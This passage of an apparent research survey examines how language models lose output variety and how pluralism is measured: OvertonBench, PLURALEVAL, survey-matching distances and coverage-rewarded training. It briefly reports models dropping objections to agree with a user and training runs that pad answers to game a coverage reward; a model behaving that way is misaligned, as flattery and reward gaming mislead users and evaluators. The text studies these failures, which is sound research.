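The probabilities a model states for its answers may also differ from the probabilities with which it would produce them. For a list of US states, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities, averaged over ten attempts, came close to how often the states appear in a large collection of web text. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly simple case.

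*Random-seed prompting* makes separate runs differ. According to the presentation slides for *SimpleStrat*, a model that played rock paper scissors chose rock in 99 of 100 games. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell a model to write a random string first and then use it to choose. For example, the model can add up the numeric codes of the characters, divide by the number of options, and use the remainder to pick one. The string "k7Qz" has the codes 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, which could stand for scissors.

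Models are bad at producing random characters, but adding many of them evens out the bias. Misaki and Akiba prove that for M options, where M is a prime number, and n independent characters, the total variation distance from equal shares is at most

(√(M − 1) / 2) × (2d₁) × (2d₂) × … × (2dₙ)

where dᵢ is the distance of character i's remainder from equal shares. If every dᵢ is 0.2 and there are three options, ten characters bring the limit down to less than 0.0001. Real characters depend on the ones before them, and a second theorem covers such cases with a more complicated way of turning the string into a choice.

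In tests with five models and five sets of target shares, the method brought the models' choices closer to the target in 24 of 25 cases, often by more than 85%. The exception was QwQ-32B's choice between two equally likely options, which was already quite even without the method. Misaki and Akiba also report more varied answers to open-ended prompts without a loss of quality. Because each run uses its own string, two users with the same prompt can get different first answers. But the model has to write extra text before each answer, and the random string doesn't add any options beyond those the model can already generate.

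### Whether a prompt can repair the loss

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports a similar result from tests with book reviews and code, where simple changes to the prompt or the sampling method were not enough to restore variety.

The Olmo 3 study is weak evidence for such a general claim, because the only fix it tried after training was to stop the Think models from writing out their reasoning. In Karouzos and colleagues' table, this doubled the distance between summaries of Reddit posts from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, although they say that it restored no variety on any task. The summaries also got worse, so some of the added variety was probably bad writing. An LLM judge preferred 38% of the summaries written with reasoning to human-written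 ones, but only 13% of those written without it.

Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they tested prompts on models from successive stages of training. They used Tulu 3, a family built on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and measured the average distance in meaning between poems as a percentage. The base model scored 45.4%. When asked for one poem at a time, the model scored 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it still scored about 30% after DPO, two thirds of the base model's score. Training had made the other poems much less likely, but the model could still write them.

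The prompt strongly affects how varied the answers are. Asking for several answers seems to increase variety more than asking for an original one, which Schaeffer and colleagues tried with metaphors.

A base model's variety also differs from people's. Zhang and colleagues took 200 conversations in which one person had tried to persuade another to donate to a charity, and had models play the person being persuaded. With verbalized sampling, the models' donations were distributed more like the real ones, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model fine-tuned on such conversations. The models' language remained more complex than the human participants'.

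So prompting can help, but it has not restored all the lost variety. Someone who types an ordinary request still gets the narrow default unless the developer adds instructions to vary the answers to every conversation and pays to generate several answers when the user may read only one.

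## Scoring whether an answer covers the viewpoints people hold

A user can learn about several viewpoints from a single answer if it sets them out. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this *Overton pluralism* and distinguishes it from two other ways a model can represent people who disagree.

### Three kinds of pluralism on one question

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" In its invented example, 50% of people want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep access as it is.

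- **Overton pluralism:** one answer sets out all the reasonable viewpoints, so here it explains all three positions.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the generator faithfully takes a specified perspective when asked to. If a user wants an answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first, the answer follows that priority throughout.
- **Distributional pluralism:** over many samples, answers occur in the same shares as in a reference population. Of 100 answers, about 50 favour broad expansion, 30 favour exemptions and 20 favour no change.

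A generator can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. If every answer covers all three positions, coverage is perfect, but the generator never produces the one-sided answers that people give, and it may keep listing all three when a user asks for one. If each answer gives a single position, and the three positions appear in 50, 30 and 20 percent of answers, the output matches the population, but each reader sees only one view. A generator that produces good arguments for any position on request may still default to broad expansion whenever the user doesn't specify a perspective.

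In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues use the term for the set of all reasonable answers to a question. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example for safety. The definition excludes settled questions, such as whether the Moon landings happened, but a poorly chosen window can still produce false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that an answer could state how much support each view has.

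### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures for Overton pluralism:

coverage = supported viewpoints in the answer / all viewpoints that people support

validity = supported viewpoints in the answer / all viewpoints in the answer

Suppose people support five viewpoints on some question. One answer presents four of them and no others, so its coverage is 0.8 and its validity is 1. Another answer presents all five plus 15 unsupported ones, so its coverage is 1 but its validity is only 0.25.

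The second answer would score higher on coverage alone, although three quarters of its viewpoints have no support. Adding a viewpoint can raise coverage but never lower it, so training or judging a generator on coverage rewards padding. Validity corrects for this only if the scorer first merges different wordings of the same view. Otherwise an answer that states one supported view in ten ways seems to contain ten valid viewpoints.

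### How OvertonBench works

To calculate coverage, researchers have to find out which viewpoints people hold and whether an answer contains them. In *OvertonBench*, people who hold a view decide whether an answer represents it. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built this test in five steps:

1. They chose 60 questions. Fifteen were political, and the other 45 covered subjects such as family, work and religion.
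2. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, with a mix of ages, genders, ethnicities and party loyalties that matched the population. Each person wrote a short opinion on three of the questions, so about 60 people answered each one.
3. Each person read answers from eight language models and rated each answer from 1 to 5 on the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?"
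4. Each person voted on at least ten opinions written by other participants, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "neutral".
5. A clustering program put people with similar votes into groups, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4.

A model's *OvertonScore* is its average coverage over the questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

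One question asked whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The votes divided participants into six groups. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them: people who wanted stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and people with a mixed position (about 5%). Its unweighted score is 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted score is about 0.66. The other seven models scored 0 by both methods because none of their answers averaged at least 4 in any group.

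The two versions of the score can differ a lot. On a climate policy question with four viewpoints, o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each covered one, so both scored 0.25. But 80% of the participants held the viewpoint o4-mini covered, and 5% held the one Llama covered.

### Scores and baselines

The table shows the scores over all 60 questions. The figures for the models are adjusted for differences in difficulty between questions.

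| Case | Viewpoints count equally | Weighted by number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Only one viewpoint per question covered (the largest, in the weighted version) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best model, DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Any of the eight answers covers the viewpoint | 0.69 | 0.77 |

On the weighted measure, seven of the eight models scored lower than they would have by satisfying only the largest group on every question. The models therefore often failed to satisfy the largest group, as well as smaller ones.

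The last row uses the answer each group likes best, so it is not a realistic target for a single answer. Eight one-sided answers could produce a high figure even if nobody would be satisfied with a text that combined them. But the row does show that for about three in ten viewpoints, the people who held them thought no answer represented them well.

Differences between the models were mostly small, and the ranking depended on the subject. On the political questions, o4-mini scored highest (0.36) and DeepSeek V3 lowest (0.22). On the other questions, DeepSeek V3 scored highest (0.49) and o4-mini was second from last (0.40). DeepSeek V3 ranked first overall largely because three quarters of the questions were not political. An earlier workshop version by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 participants and 30 political questions, ranked o4-mini first.

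### How grouping people changes the score

The unweighted score depends heavily on how finely the program divides people. On the gun question, combining the four uncovered groups into one would raise o4-mini's score from 2/6 to 2/3. The combined group would still be uncovered, because its average rating can't reach 4 when all four groups' averages are below 4. The weighted score would stay at 0.66.

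Among the political questions, the number of viewpoints ranged from 3 on trans rights to 19 on firing government workers. With about 60 people per question, 19 groups average only about three members each, and some "viewpoints" belonged to a single person. On a question about gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of 13 viewpoints, but those two accounted for 82% of the participants. About 11 people held the other 11 viewpoints, and Claude's unweighted score was only 0.15 mainly because its answer did not satisfy them. One person in 60 is hardly a significant swath of the population, so on questions like this the weighted score seems closer to the original definition of a reasonable answer.

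Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked the groups by comparing votes within and between them. People approved of 85% of the opinions from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, and disapproved of 6% and 38% respectively. These differences are large, but some difference was inevitable because the program used the same votes to form the groups. A check with votes that the program had not used would be stronger evidence.

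The result also depends on the threshold of 4. If three people in a group give ratings of 4, 4 and 3, their average is 3.67 and the viewpoint is uncovered, but it would be covered if the last person had also given a 4. The rule is also stricter than the paper's formal definition, which counts a viewpoint as covered if most of its holders feel represented. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2 average only 3.8, so the viewpoint is uncovered even though three of the five people clearly feel represented.

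When the researchers lowered the threshold to between 3.6 and 3.9, the same three models stayed on top. The rank correlation with the original order was typically 0.64 for the unweighted score, which means about five of the 28 pairs of models changed order. They call the ranking highly robust, but this seems too strong for the models below the top three. Even a stable ranking would not justify the absolute scores, since lowering the threshold can only raise them.

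### Whether feeling represented is the right test

People who hold a view are good judges of whether an answer states it fairly. The main alternative is *natural language inference*, in which a program judges whether one text implies another. Poole-Dayan and colleagues first tried this but abandoned it because it failed on longer texts and on sentences with several claims.

However, a person's rating of how well an answer represents them can reflect more than how well it states their view. A supporter of stricter gun laws might give a balanced answer a 3 because half of it argues against stricter laws, even if the other half states their view perfectly. That could explain why seven answers to the gun question satisfied no group, including the majority. Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer a related explanation for the low weighted scores: people with the same view do not always agree on whether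 an answer represents it.

If balance itself lowers ratings, a score of 1 may be impossible, and the gap between 0.39 and 1 exaggerates how much the models leave out. The participants rated only models' answers. Adding an answer that experts wrote to include every viewpoint would show what score is achievable. Participants could also say separately whether an answer states their view accurately and whether it gives that view enough space.

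The OvertonScore also has no equivalent of validity, so including a position that nobody holds does not lower an answer's score unless the extra text makes readers feel less well represented.

Feeling represented by an answer is different from finding it neutral. For seven of the models, Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage on the political questions with scores from *Model Slant*, an earlier study in which people judged which of two answers was more politically slanted. Models with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral (a correlation of −0.41), possibly because a vague, centrist answer looks neutral but leaves out minority views, while an answer that includes them can look biased. But with seven models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence of a trade-off. Still, high coverage does not guarantee that a model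 seems neutral, since o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions but *Model Slant* ranked it as the second most slanted model.

### Predicting the ratings with a language model

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether an LLM judge could predict people's ratings of answers to the political questions. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written opinion and that person's ratings of seven answers, and asked it to predict the rating of the eighth. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the average of the person's other seven ratings as the prediction gave an error of 0.70, so the judge added little.

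The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' scores from human raters and their scores from the judge. The researchers replaced the human ratings of one model at a time with the judge's and kept the human ratings of the other seven, which makes a high correlation much easier to get. Ranking all eight models by the paper's predicted scores gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge put first and people put seventh. Any method would have trouble reproducing the human ranking because the human scores are close together, but the low correlation is still a reason for developers to be careful about using this judge to choose between similar models.

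### Viewpoints from online discussions

Researchers can collect opinions that people have already published instead of asking for new ones. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1,200 Reddit discussions from forums about economics, politics and whether someone behaved badly in a personal conflict. Its method, *PLURALEVAL*, splits each comment into single claims, groups similar claims and summarises each group as one viewpoint. A language model then judges whether an answer contains each viewpoint. The scores include coverage, called recall as in information retrieval, and validity, called precision.

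Measured this way, models cover fewer viewpoints when the user reveals a belief. For example, a model may leave out objections to a policy after the user says they support it. Revealing a belief also lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy, from 77.4% to 71.2%, at picking the more popular of two opinions about personal conflicts. OvertonBench can't detect this effect because the models it tested answered without knowing anything about the reader. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that the main failure of current assistants is their tendency to agree with the user, not insufficient coverage. The two failures overlap, since a model that leaves out objections to agree with the user also covers fewer viewpoints.

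PLURALEVAL depends on its judge, much as the automated version of OvertonBench does. In a check of 100 pairs, the judge agreed with people 80% of the time. Most of its errors were lenient ones, in which it accepted an opinion that was on the same topic but subtly different. Mundada and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that this leniency does not affect comparisons between models because it applies to every model. That would be true only if it helped all models equally, and it might help models that write long or vague answers more than others.

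One reviewer objected that the version under review counted the viewpoints a model covered across several answers, although a user normally sees only one answer. A model could therefore score well by giving a different one-sided opinion in each answer. Another reviewer asked for evidence that people find higher-scoring answers more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that this is hard to test because the judges would have to know all the viewpoints in the discussion. OvertonBench avoids this difficulty by asking each person only about their own viewpoint.

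### What counts as one viewpoint

Both methods require deciding when two opinions are the same. *PERSPECTRA*, from Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), tests how well language models do this. It measures whether models recognise viewpoints in a text, not whether they include them in their own answers.

The researchers took 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a website where users organise arguments for and against a claim. GPT-4o expanded each opinion into five arguments of about 100 words in the style of Reddit comments, for a total of 3,810. In one task, a model reads several of these arguments joined together and counts the distinct opinions. One text contained eight arguments about schools but only four opinions. Four of the arguments were different wordings of one opinion, that pressure to conform harms students' mental health.

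People gave the exact number 44% of the time, compared with 36.2% for the best model, QwQ-32B. But people's counts were off by 1.01 on average, while GPT-4o-mini's were off by 0.94. Nie and colleagues write that people clearly outperformed every model, which on this task is true for exact counts but not for average error. On 47 texts that all 12 models got wrong, 71.5% of the models' answers were too high, which suggests that the models often counted a reworded opinion as a new one. A scorer with this tendency would give a higher score to an answer that repeats itself. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

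The low human accuracy suggests that the number of viewpoints depends partly on convention. Kialo lists "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" and "Trophy hunting benefits local communities" as separate opinions, but a reader could reasonably treat them as two reasons for one view.

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared generated book reviews with human ones and showed that coverage can depend greatly on what is counted. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as a range of personas, its reviews covered 98% of the individual aspects that people discussed. Coverage was considerably lower for every model when the researchers counted whole perspectives, meaning the combinations of aspects that appear together in a review. A set of reviews can therefore mention nearly everything people mention and still miss many of the ways people combine those points.

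### Who decides what is reasonable

None of these methods determines which viewpoints an answer ought to include. OvertonBench counts every group that emerges from the votes, whether or not its view is reasonable by Sorensen and colleagues' definition. PLURALEVAL represents people who comment on certain Reddit forums, and one reviewer noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit. PERSPECTRA relies on the users and moderators of Kialo.

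The reference population affects the result even when the method stays the same. OvertonBench had only US participants. They may group together views on guns or health care that people elsewhere would separate, and they may not hold some views that are common in other countries. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by October 2026 and found none that met their criteria for measuring Overton pluralism separately by country or social group.

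Leaving out factual questions does not fully avoid the problem. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* points out that a factual question can have several legitimate answers, depending on whose authorities one recognises. It tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database, and none reliably acknowledged the disputes. But a dispute does not show that each side has good evidence.

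A compromise is to publish the list of viewpoints, along with who supplied it and how many people hold each one. Readers can then see whether a low score comes from omitting a common moral position or one participant's unusual opinion.

### Training a model for coverage

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, tested whether training can increase coverage. They started with *ValuePrism*, a collection of social situations with machine-written perspectives that people had reviewed. After removing repetitions, they had a language model add perspectives where a situation had fewer than five. They fine-tuned small models to list perspectives and then summarise them, and continued with reinforcement learning. The reward had three parts:

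- up to 1.5 for coverage, the share of the reference perspectives that the answer matches
- up to 0.3 for uniqueness, the share of the listed perspectives that remains after merging near-duplicates
- up to 0.2 for following the required format

An embedding model matches each perspective listed in an answer to at most one reference perspective. Suppose there are five reference perspectives, and an answer lists six perspectives, two of which are near-duplicates. If three of the six match different reference perspectives, coverage is 3/5 and uniqueness is 5/6.

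The experiment confirmed that rewarding coverage alone leads to padding. Without the uniqueness reward, answers kept getting longer during training, but coverage on the test questions did not improve. On questions with five reference perspectives, the coverage score was 53.9 without the reward and 54.6 with it. A much larger uniqueness reward, weighted equally with coverage, reduced the score to 43.7.

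However, an answer that lists 20 different positions gets a perfect uniqueness score even if nobody holds 15 of them, and the reward doesn't directly penalize unsupported views.

The table compares the trained models, given an ordinary prompt, with their original versions, instructed to include several perspectives. The middle column shows results from natural language inference on held-out ValuePrism situations. The last column shows results from a version of OvertonBench in which Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the human raters.

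| Model | ValuePrism test, before → after | Adjusted OvertonBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.1 → 43.9 | 0.295 → 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.2 → 46.7 | 0.326 → 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 → 45.6 | 0.394 → 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 → 47.2 | 0.337 → 0.428 |

Every model improved on both tests, but by much less on OvertonBench. For Qwen3 8B, the relative gain was 73% on the ValuePrism test and 27% on OvertonBench. The larger gain probably comes partly from the model learning what ValuePrism's perspectives are like and how they are worded. GPT-5.4, a much larger model given only an instruction to include several perspectives, scored 39.2 on the ValuePrism test, lower than Qwen3 8B, and 0.441 on OvertonBench, slightly higher than Qwen3 8B.

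The OvertonBench gains are better evidence that coverage improved on new questions, because the benchmark's questions and viewpoints came from a different source. But the scores are based on a language model's predictions of how people would rate the answers. No one has tested whether people with different views would feel better represented by the trained models.

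## Matching the shares of answers in a population

A generator has distributional pluralism if its answers occur in the same shares as a population's. Researchers mostly test this with multiple-choice questions from opinion polls, because polls record what share of people choose each answer.

### From a survey to a score

Scoring takes three steps:

1. Take the share of people who chose each answer.
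2. Obtain the share of the model's answers that goes to each option.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets of shares, and average it over many questions.

In the invented city from the previous section, 50% of people want to expand car-free streets broadly, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change. If a model gives these positions shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, the total variation distance is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2, so a fifth of the model's probability would have to move to match the city.

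Total variation ignores the order of the options. Suppose everyone picks "a great deal" on a four-step scale that ends in "not at all". A model that always picks "a fair amount", one step away, has a distance of 1, and so does a model that always picks "not at all". *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many steps along the scale the shares have to move to match. Divided by the maximum of three steps, the two models' distances are 1/3 and 1.

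### The first results

Santurkar and colleagues built *OpinionQA*, a set of 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked US adults, with separate results for 60 demographic groups. They tested nine models, all now obsolete. Every group's opinions were closer to those of the whole population than any model's answers were. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback generally matched the population less closely than its base models did. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer.

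In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from international surveys. They put the questions to a model made by Anthropic, and its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the questions were translated into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, the model's answers were still not closest to those of people who speak those languages. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians surveyed chose it.

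Both studies calculated the model's answer shares from its token probabilities, and later work suggests that this choice accounts for part of the mismatch. Santurkar and colleagues also left open whether the opinions a model expresses on multiple-choice questions would appear in its ordinary prose.

### Three ways to obtain a model's shares

- **Token probabilities.** The researcher labels the options A, B, C and so on, reads off the probability of each letter as the model's next token, and rescales these to add up to 1.
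- **Repeated sampling.** The researcher asks the question many times and counts the answers. Often each request describes a different persona.
- **Stated shares.** The model writes down the percentage of people who would choose each option.

If a model replies with just a letter, the probabilities it assigns to the letters should match the shares of answers from repeated sampling at a temperature of 1, apart from chance variation. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that the two agreed closely on World Values Survey questions, but it cites earlier work in which the first token did not always match the answer the model went on to write.

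*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the methods on questions about US opinions, international opinions and how likely people were to read each of 235 books. For sampling, the model wrote 30 answers in a row, such as "ABBBA…", instead of answering 30 separate requests. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human shares when the prompt named a group of people.

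| Model | Token probabilities | 30 answers in a row | Stated shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

The token probabilities were less accurate than giving every option an equal share, which would score 0.363. Part of the difference between the last two columns is due to chance, since even 30 random draws from the true human shares would be 0.115 away from them on average.

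Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess the shares for the US opinion and book questions. These guesses were off by 0.250 on average, compared with 0.204 for the shares GPT-4 stated. The researchers don't find GPT-4's smaller error very encouraging, because people are known to be bad at guessing what supporters of the other party think, and nobody would base a survey on such guesses.

### Models describe shares better than they sample from them

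An opinion question can't fully separate a model's information about the shares of answers in a population from its ability to produce answers in those shares. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, removed this problem by putting the target shares in the prompt. They told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. GPT-4o answered A in all 200 separate requests, but gave 70% and 30% when they asked it to describe the distribution instead.

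Raising the temperature can't fix this. For some targets, the model's most probable token was more than a million times as probable as the next one. Bringing that ratio down to 70:30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's limit is 2. Instruction training makes the problem worse. In three model families, the average distance from such targets was about 0.2 for the base versions and 0.34 to 0.54 for the instruction-tuned ones.

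Jang and colleagues found the same gap on 100 OpinionQA questions. The distance from the survey was 0.46 when GPT-4o answered as 100 personas, each with six attributes such as age and party, and 0.22 when it stated the shares in one reply. Giving the personas the attributes of actual respondents did not reduce the distance (0.48).

In a smaller test with 50 requests for each persona-question pair, 57% of the pairs produced the same answer every time. That would be reasonable if each persona represented one person, but people who share a persona's six attributes often disagree.

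Varying the order of the options and the wording of the question between requests reduced the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. Almost any added variety would have reduced it for a model this repetitive, but this variety wasn't just noise. The differences between Democratic and Republican personas also correlated more strongly with the real differences (0.68, up from 0.57).

Newer models differ widely in how much their answers vary. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 258 experiments from cognitive science, with questions such as how much blame someone deserves for an accident. Repeated samples from GPT-5.2 recovered 72% of the variability among people, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. On text experiments, Gemini's median distance from the human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.29 with ten samples per question and 0.11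 when it stated the shares of answers directly. Using only ten samples adds some distance by chance, but chance hardly explains why the samples vary so little.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) confirms that most general-purpose models are more accurate when they state a distribution than when they are sampled, but models trained on data about human behaviour tend to do better when sampled. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second for its samples and last for its stated shares.

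### What stated shares can show

A model that states the right percentages for a population may still give all its users the same answer. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models to predict the answers of people in particular countries. On 37% of World Values Survey questions, the answer with the highest stated share was not the one with the highest token probability. A good score for stated shares is therefore not evidence of distributional pluralism, which concerns the answers a generator produces. A developer could draw answers at random in proportion to the stated shares, much as verbalized sampling does, but then the evaluation should cover the whole procedure.

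Liu and colleagues also found that stated shares and token probabilities were about equally good at identifying a country's most common answer. Stated shares scored better because they were spread out, as human answers are, while token probabilities were concentrated on one or two options.

The score can be misleading because a guess that gives every option an equal share does well for any population whose answers are nearly evenly spread. When OLMo 3.1 32B was not told which country to represent, the shares it stated fit Mongolia second best out of 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolia's answers happen to be spread almost evenly. Comparing the model's score with that of an equal-shares guess in each country would expose such cases.

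The shares a model states can be consistent but inaccurate. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had nine models state how likely various travellers were to choose each of 300 US airports. Each model soon settled on the same favourites when asked repeatedly. But the models, even three sizes of Llama, disagreed strongly with one another, so they can't all be right about the same travellers.

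### Correct totals, wrong groups

A model can match the shares of answers in a population exactly and still be wrong about every person in it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size.

| | People who choose A | Model's share for A | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Group 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The errors cancel because the model has swapped the groups. Scoring each group separately reveals the mistake, but a model can have a small distance within a group and still omit an answer. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers and the model gives 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1 even though the model never gives the answer that 10% of people choose.

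Scoring each group separately can also miss changes in the differences between groups. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another say yes. A model that gives 50% for both has a distance of 0.1 in each country and erases the difference between them. A model that gives 70% and 30% has the same distances but doubles the difference. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) tests for both errors. Across four models and two survey subjects, the prompting method that most often scored best on ordinary distance measures also shrank the differences between countries the most.

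In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a benchmark of simulated respondents, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) mainly found that models exaggerate the link between people's characteristics and their answers. They gave four models the demographic details of real participants in the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. The overall shares of answers looked accurate, especially when the models gave a probability for each answer. But political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real participants' confidence in banks, and up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

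The lack of variety within groups could produce much of this exaggeration. If 55% of one party and 45% of the other say yes, a model that gives every persona its party's most common answer turns a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. If the parties are the same size, the model's overall share of yes answers would still be correct, at 50%. This can't be the whole explanation, because the exaggeration remained when the models gave probabilities instead of single answers.

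The language models predicted individuals' answers no better than a table of the answers that people with similar demographics usually give. On the US questions, the table and the best language model were both right 58.9% of the time, while a simple statistical model was right 62.2% of the time. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time and the language models at most 27.7%.

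Chen and colleagues then used the simulated answers to identify which group holds an attitude most strongly, as a company might before advertising. The models' answers pointed to the wrong group in 50 to 72% of cases. A good overall match therefore does little to show that simulated answers capture how groups differ.

### How exact the human shares are

The survey shares are estimates too. For a share p among n randomly chosen people, the standard error is

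√(p(1 − p) / n)

If 50% of 100 respondents choose an answer, the standard error of that share is 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. With 1,000 respondents, it extends about 3 points. But a group that makes up a tenth of the larger survey has only 100 members, so the interval for that group again extends about 10 points either way.

Even a perfect model would therefore not score 0. On a question with two options, its average distance from the answers of 100 people would be about 0.04. Dividing people by age, sex and religion at once may reveal real differences, but it leaves fewer people in each group, and random differences between small groups can look like disagreements. Comparing random halves of the respondents, as Wu and colleagues did, shows how large these random differences are.

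The formula covers only random error. Wu and Bodhwani point out that question wording, the order of the options, translation and the date of the survey also affect the share of people who choose each answer. A gap between two countries may partly reflect how interviewers asked the question.

### Steering towards a group or a value

Steerable pluralism requires a generator to take a specified perspective faithfully, so a test has to check whether the answers move toward that perspective. *Benchmarking Pluralistic Alignment Through Persona-Conditioned Behavioral Evaluation* reports that some models' responses differed from their default by almost 12 percent when the prompt included a persona. This shows that the persona had an effect, but a stereotype could have caused the same change.

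Wu and Bodhwani's measure compares the model with the group before and after steering:

improvement = distance of the default answers from the group − distance of the steered answers from the group

A positive value means that steering brought the model closer. Steering can also increase the error on a question, as it did in the early GlobalOpinionQA experiments. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model answered "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time by default. When they asked how someone from Russia would respond, this rose to 73.9%. Only about 31% of Russians had given that answer, the same as in the United States. Steering therefore increased the error from about 30 points to about 43, although it brought the model closer to Russian opinion over the whole set of questions.

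Meister and colleagues found stereotypes on a less political subject, how likely people are to read a given book. When models were told to answer as Democrats, 25% of their answers were "very likely", compared with 12% of real Democrats' answers. Only 13% were "very unlikely", compared with 33% of the real answers. Giving the models the group's real answers to five similar questions made the simulated shares much more accurate. This method is probably better where such data exist, but it can't be used for a group that nobody has surveyed.

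A good test should also include questions on which groups hardly differ, since steering should barely change the model's answers to them. Wu and Bodhwani recommend rewording the group's description as well, to check that the result doesn't depend on one phrase.

Some developers steer models towards a group's most common answer, so if 55% of the group says yes, the model should always say yes. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), which trains models this way, acknowledges that this discards all disagreement within a group, but notes that steerable pluralism does not require a model to reproduce that disagreement. The right target depends on the request. Someone who wants to practise arguing with a Republican needs one coherent opponent. If the user asks what Republicans think, the model should describe how their opinions are divided.

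When an answer is meant to reflect a value, such as access for people with limited mobility, there may be no survey to compare it with, so total variation can't be calculated. Judges would have to check whether the answer is consistent with the value, and people who hold the value could say whether the answer represents them well.

### When matching a population is a sensible aim

Matching makes sense for a researcher who is piloting a questionnaire and wants a rough forecast of the answers. A model can provide one by stating the shares directly, without simulating individuals. Jang and colleagues warn that nobody can check how accurate such a forecast is for a new population until real people have answered. A simulation in which artificial people talk or trade with each other has to get the variety within each group right as well as the total.

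Matching a population's shares of answers is a much weaker aim for an assistant that gives advice. Santurkar and colleagues describe their scores as a probe, not a benchmark to optimise indiscriminately, and note that a perfect match would include a population's racist views. Wu and Bodhwani add that a tool for public debate might deliberately give a rare argument more than its proportional share of space.

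A developer who wants to match human opinion still has to choose whose opinion to match. No default can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. For an assistant with users worldwide, counting every person equally, every country equally or every user equally would give three different targets, and developers can't use a distance measure to choose between them.

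## What disagreement between annotators measures

Unlike pollsters, the people who build datasets for language models have often not expected people to give different answers. They ask annotators questions that seem to have one right answer, such as whether a comment is hateful. Traditionally, they collect a few labels for each item, keep the majority's choice as the *gold label*, and treat disagreement as a sign of careless annotators or a badly designed task. If the disagreement reflects real differences in judgment, keeping only the majority's choice discards the information a developer needs to represent more than one answer.

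### From noise to information

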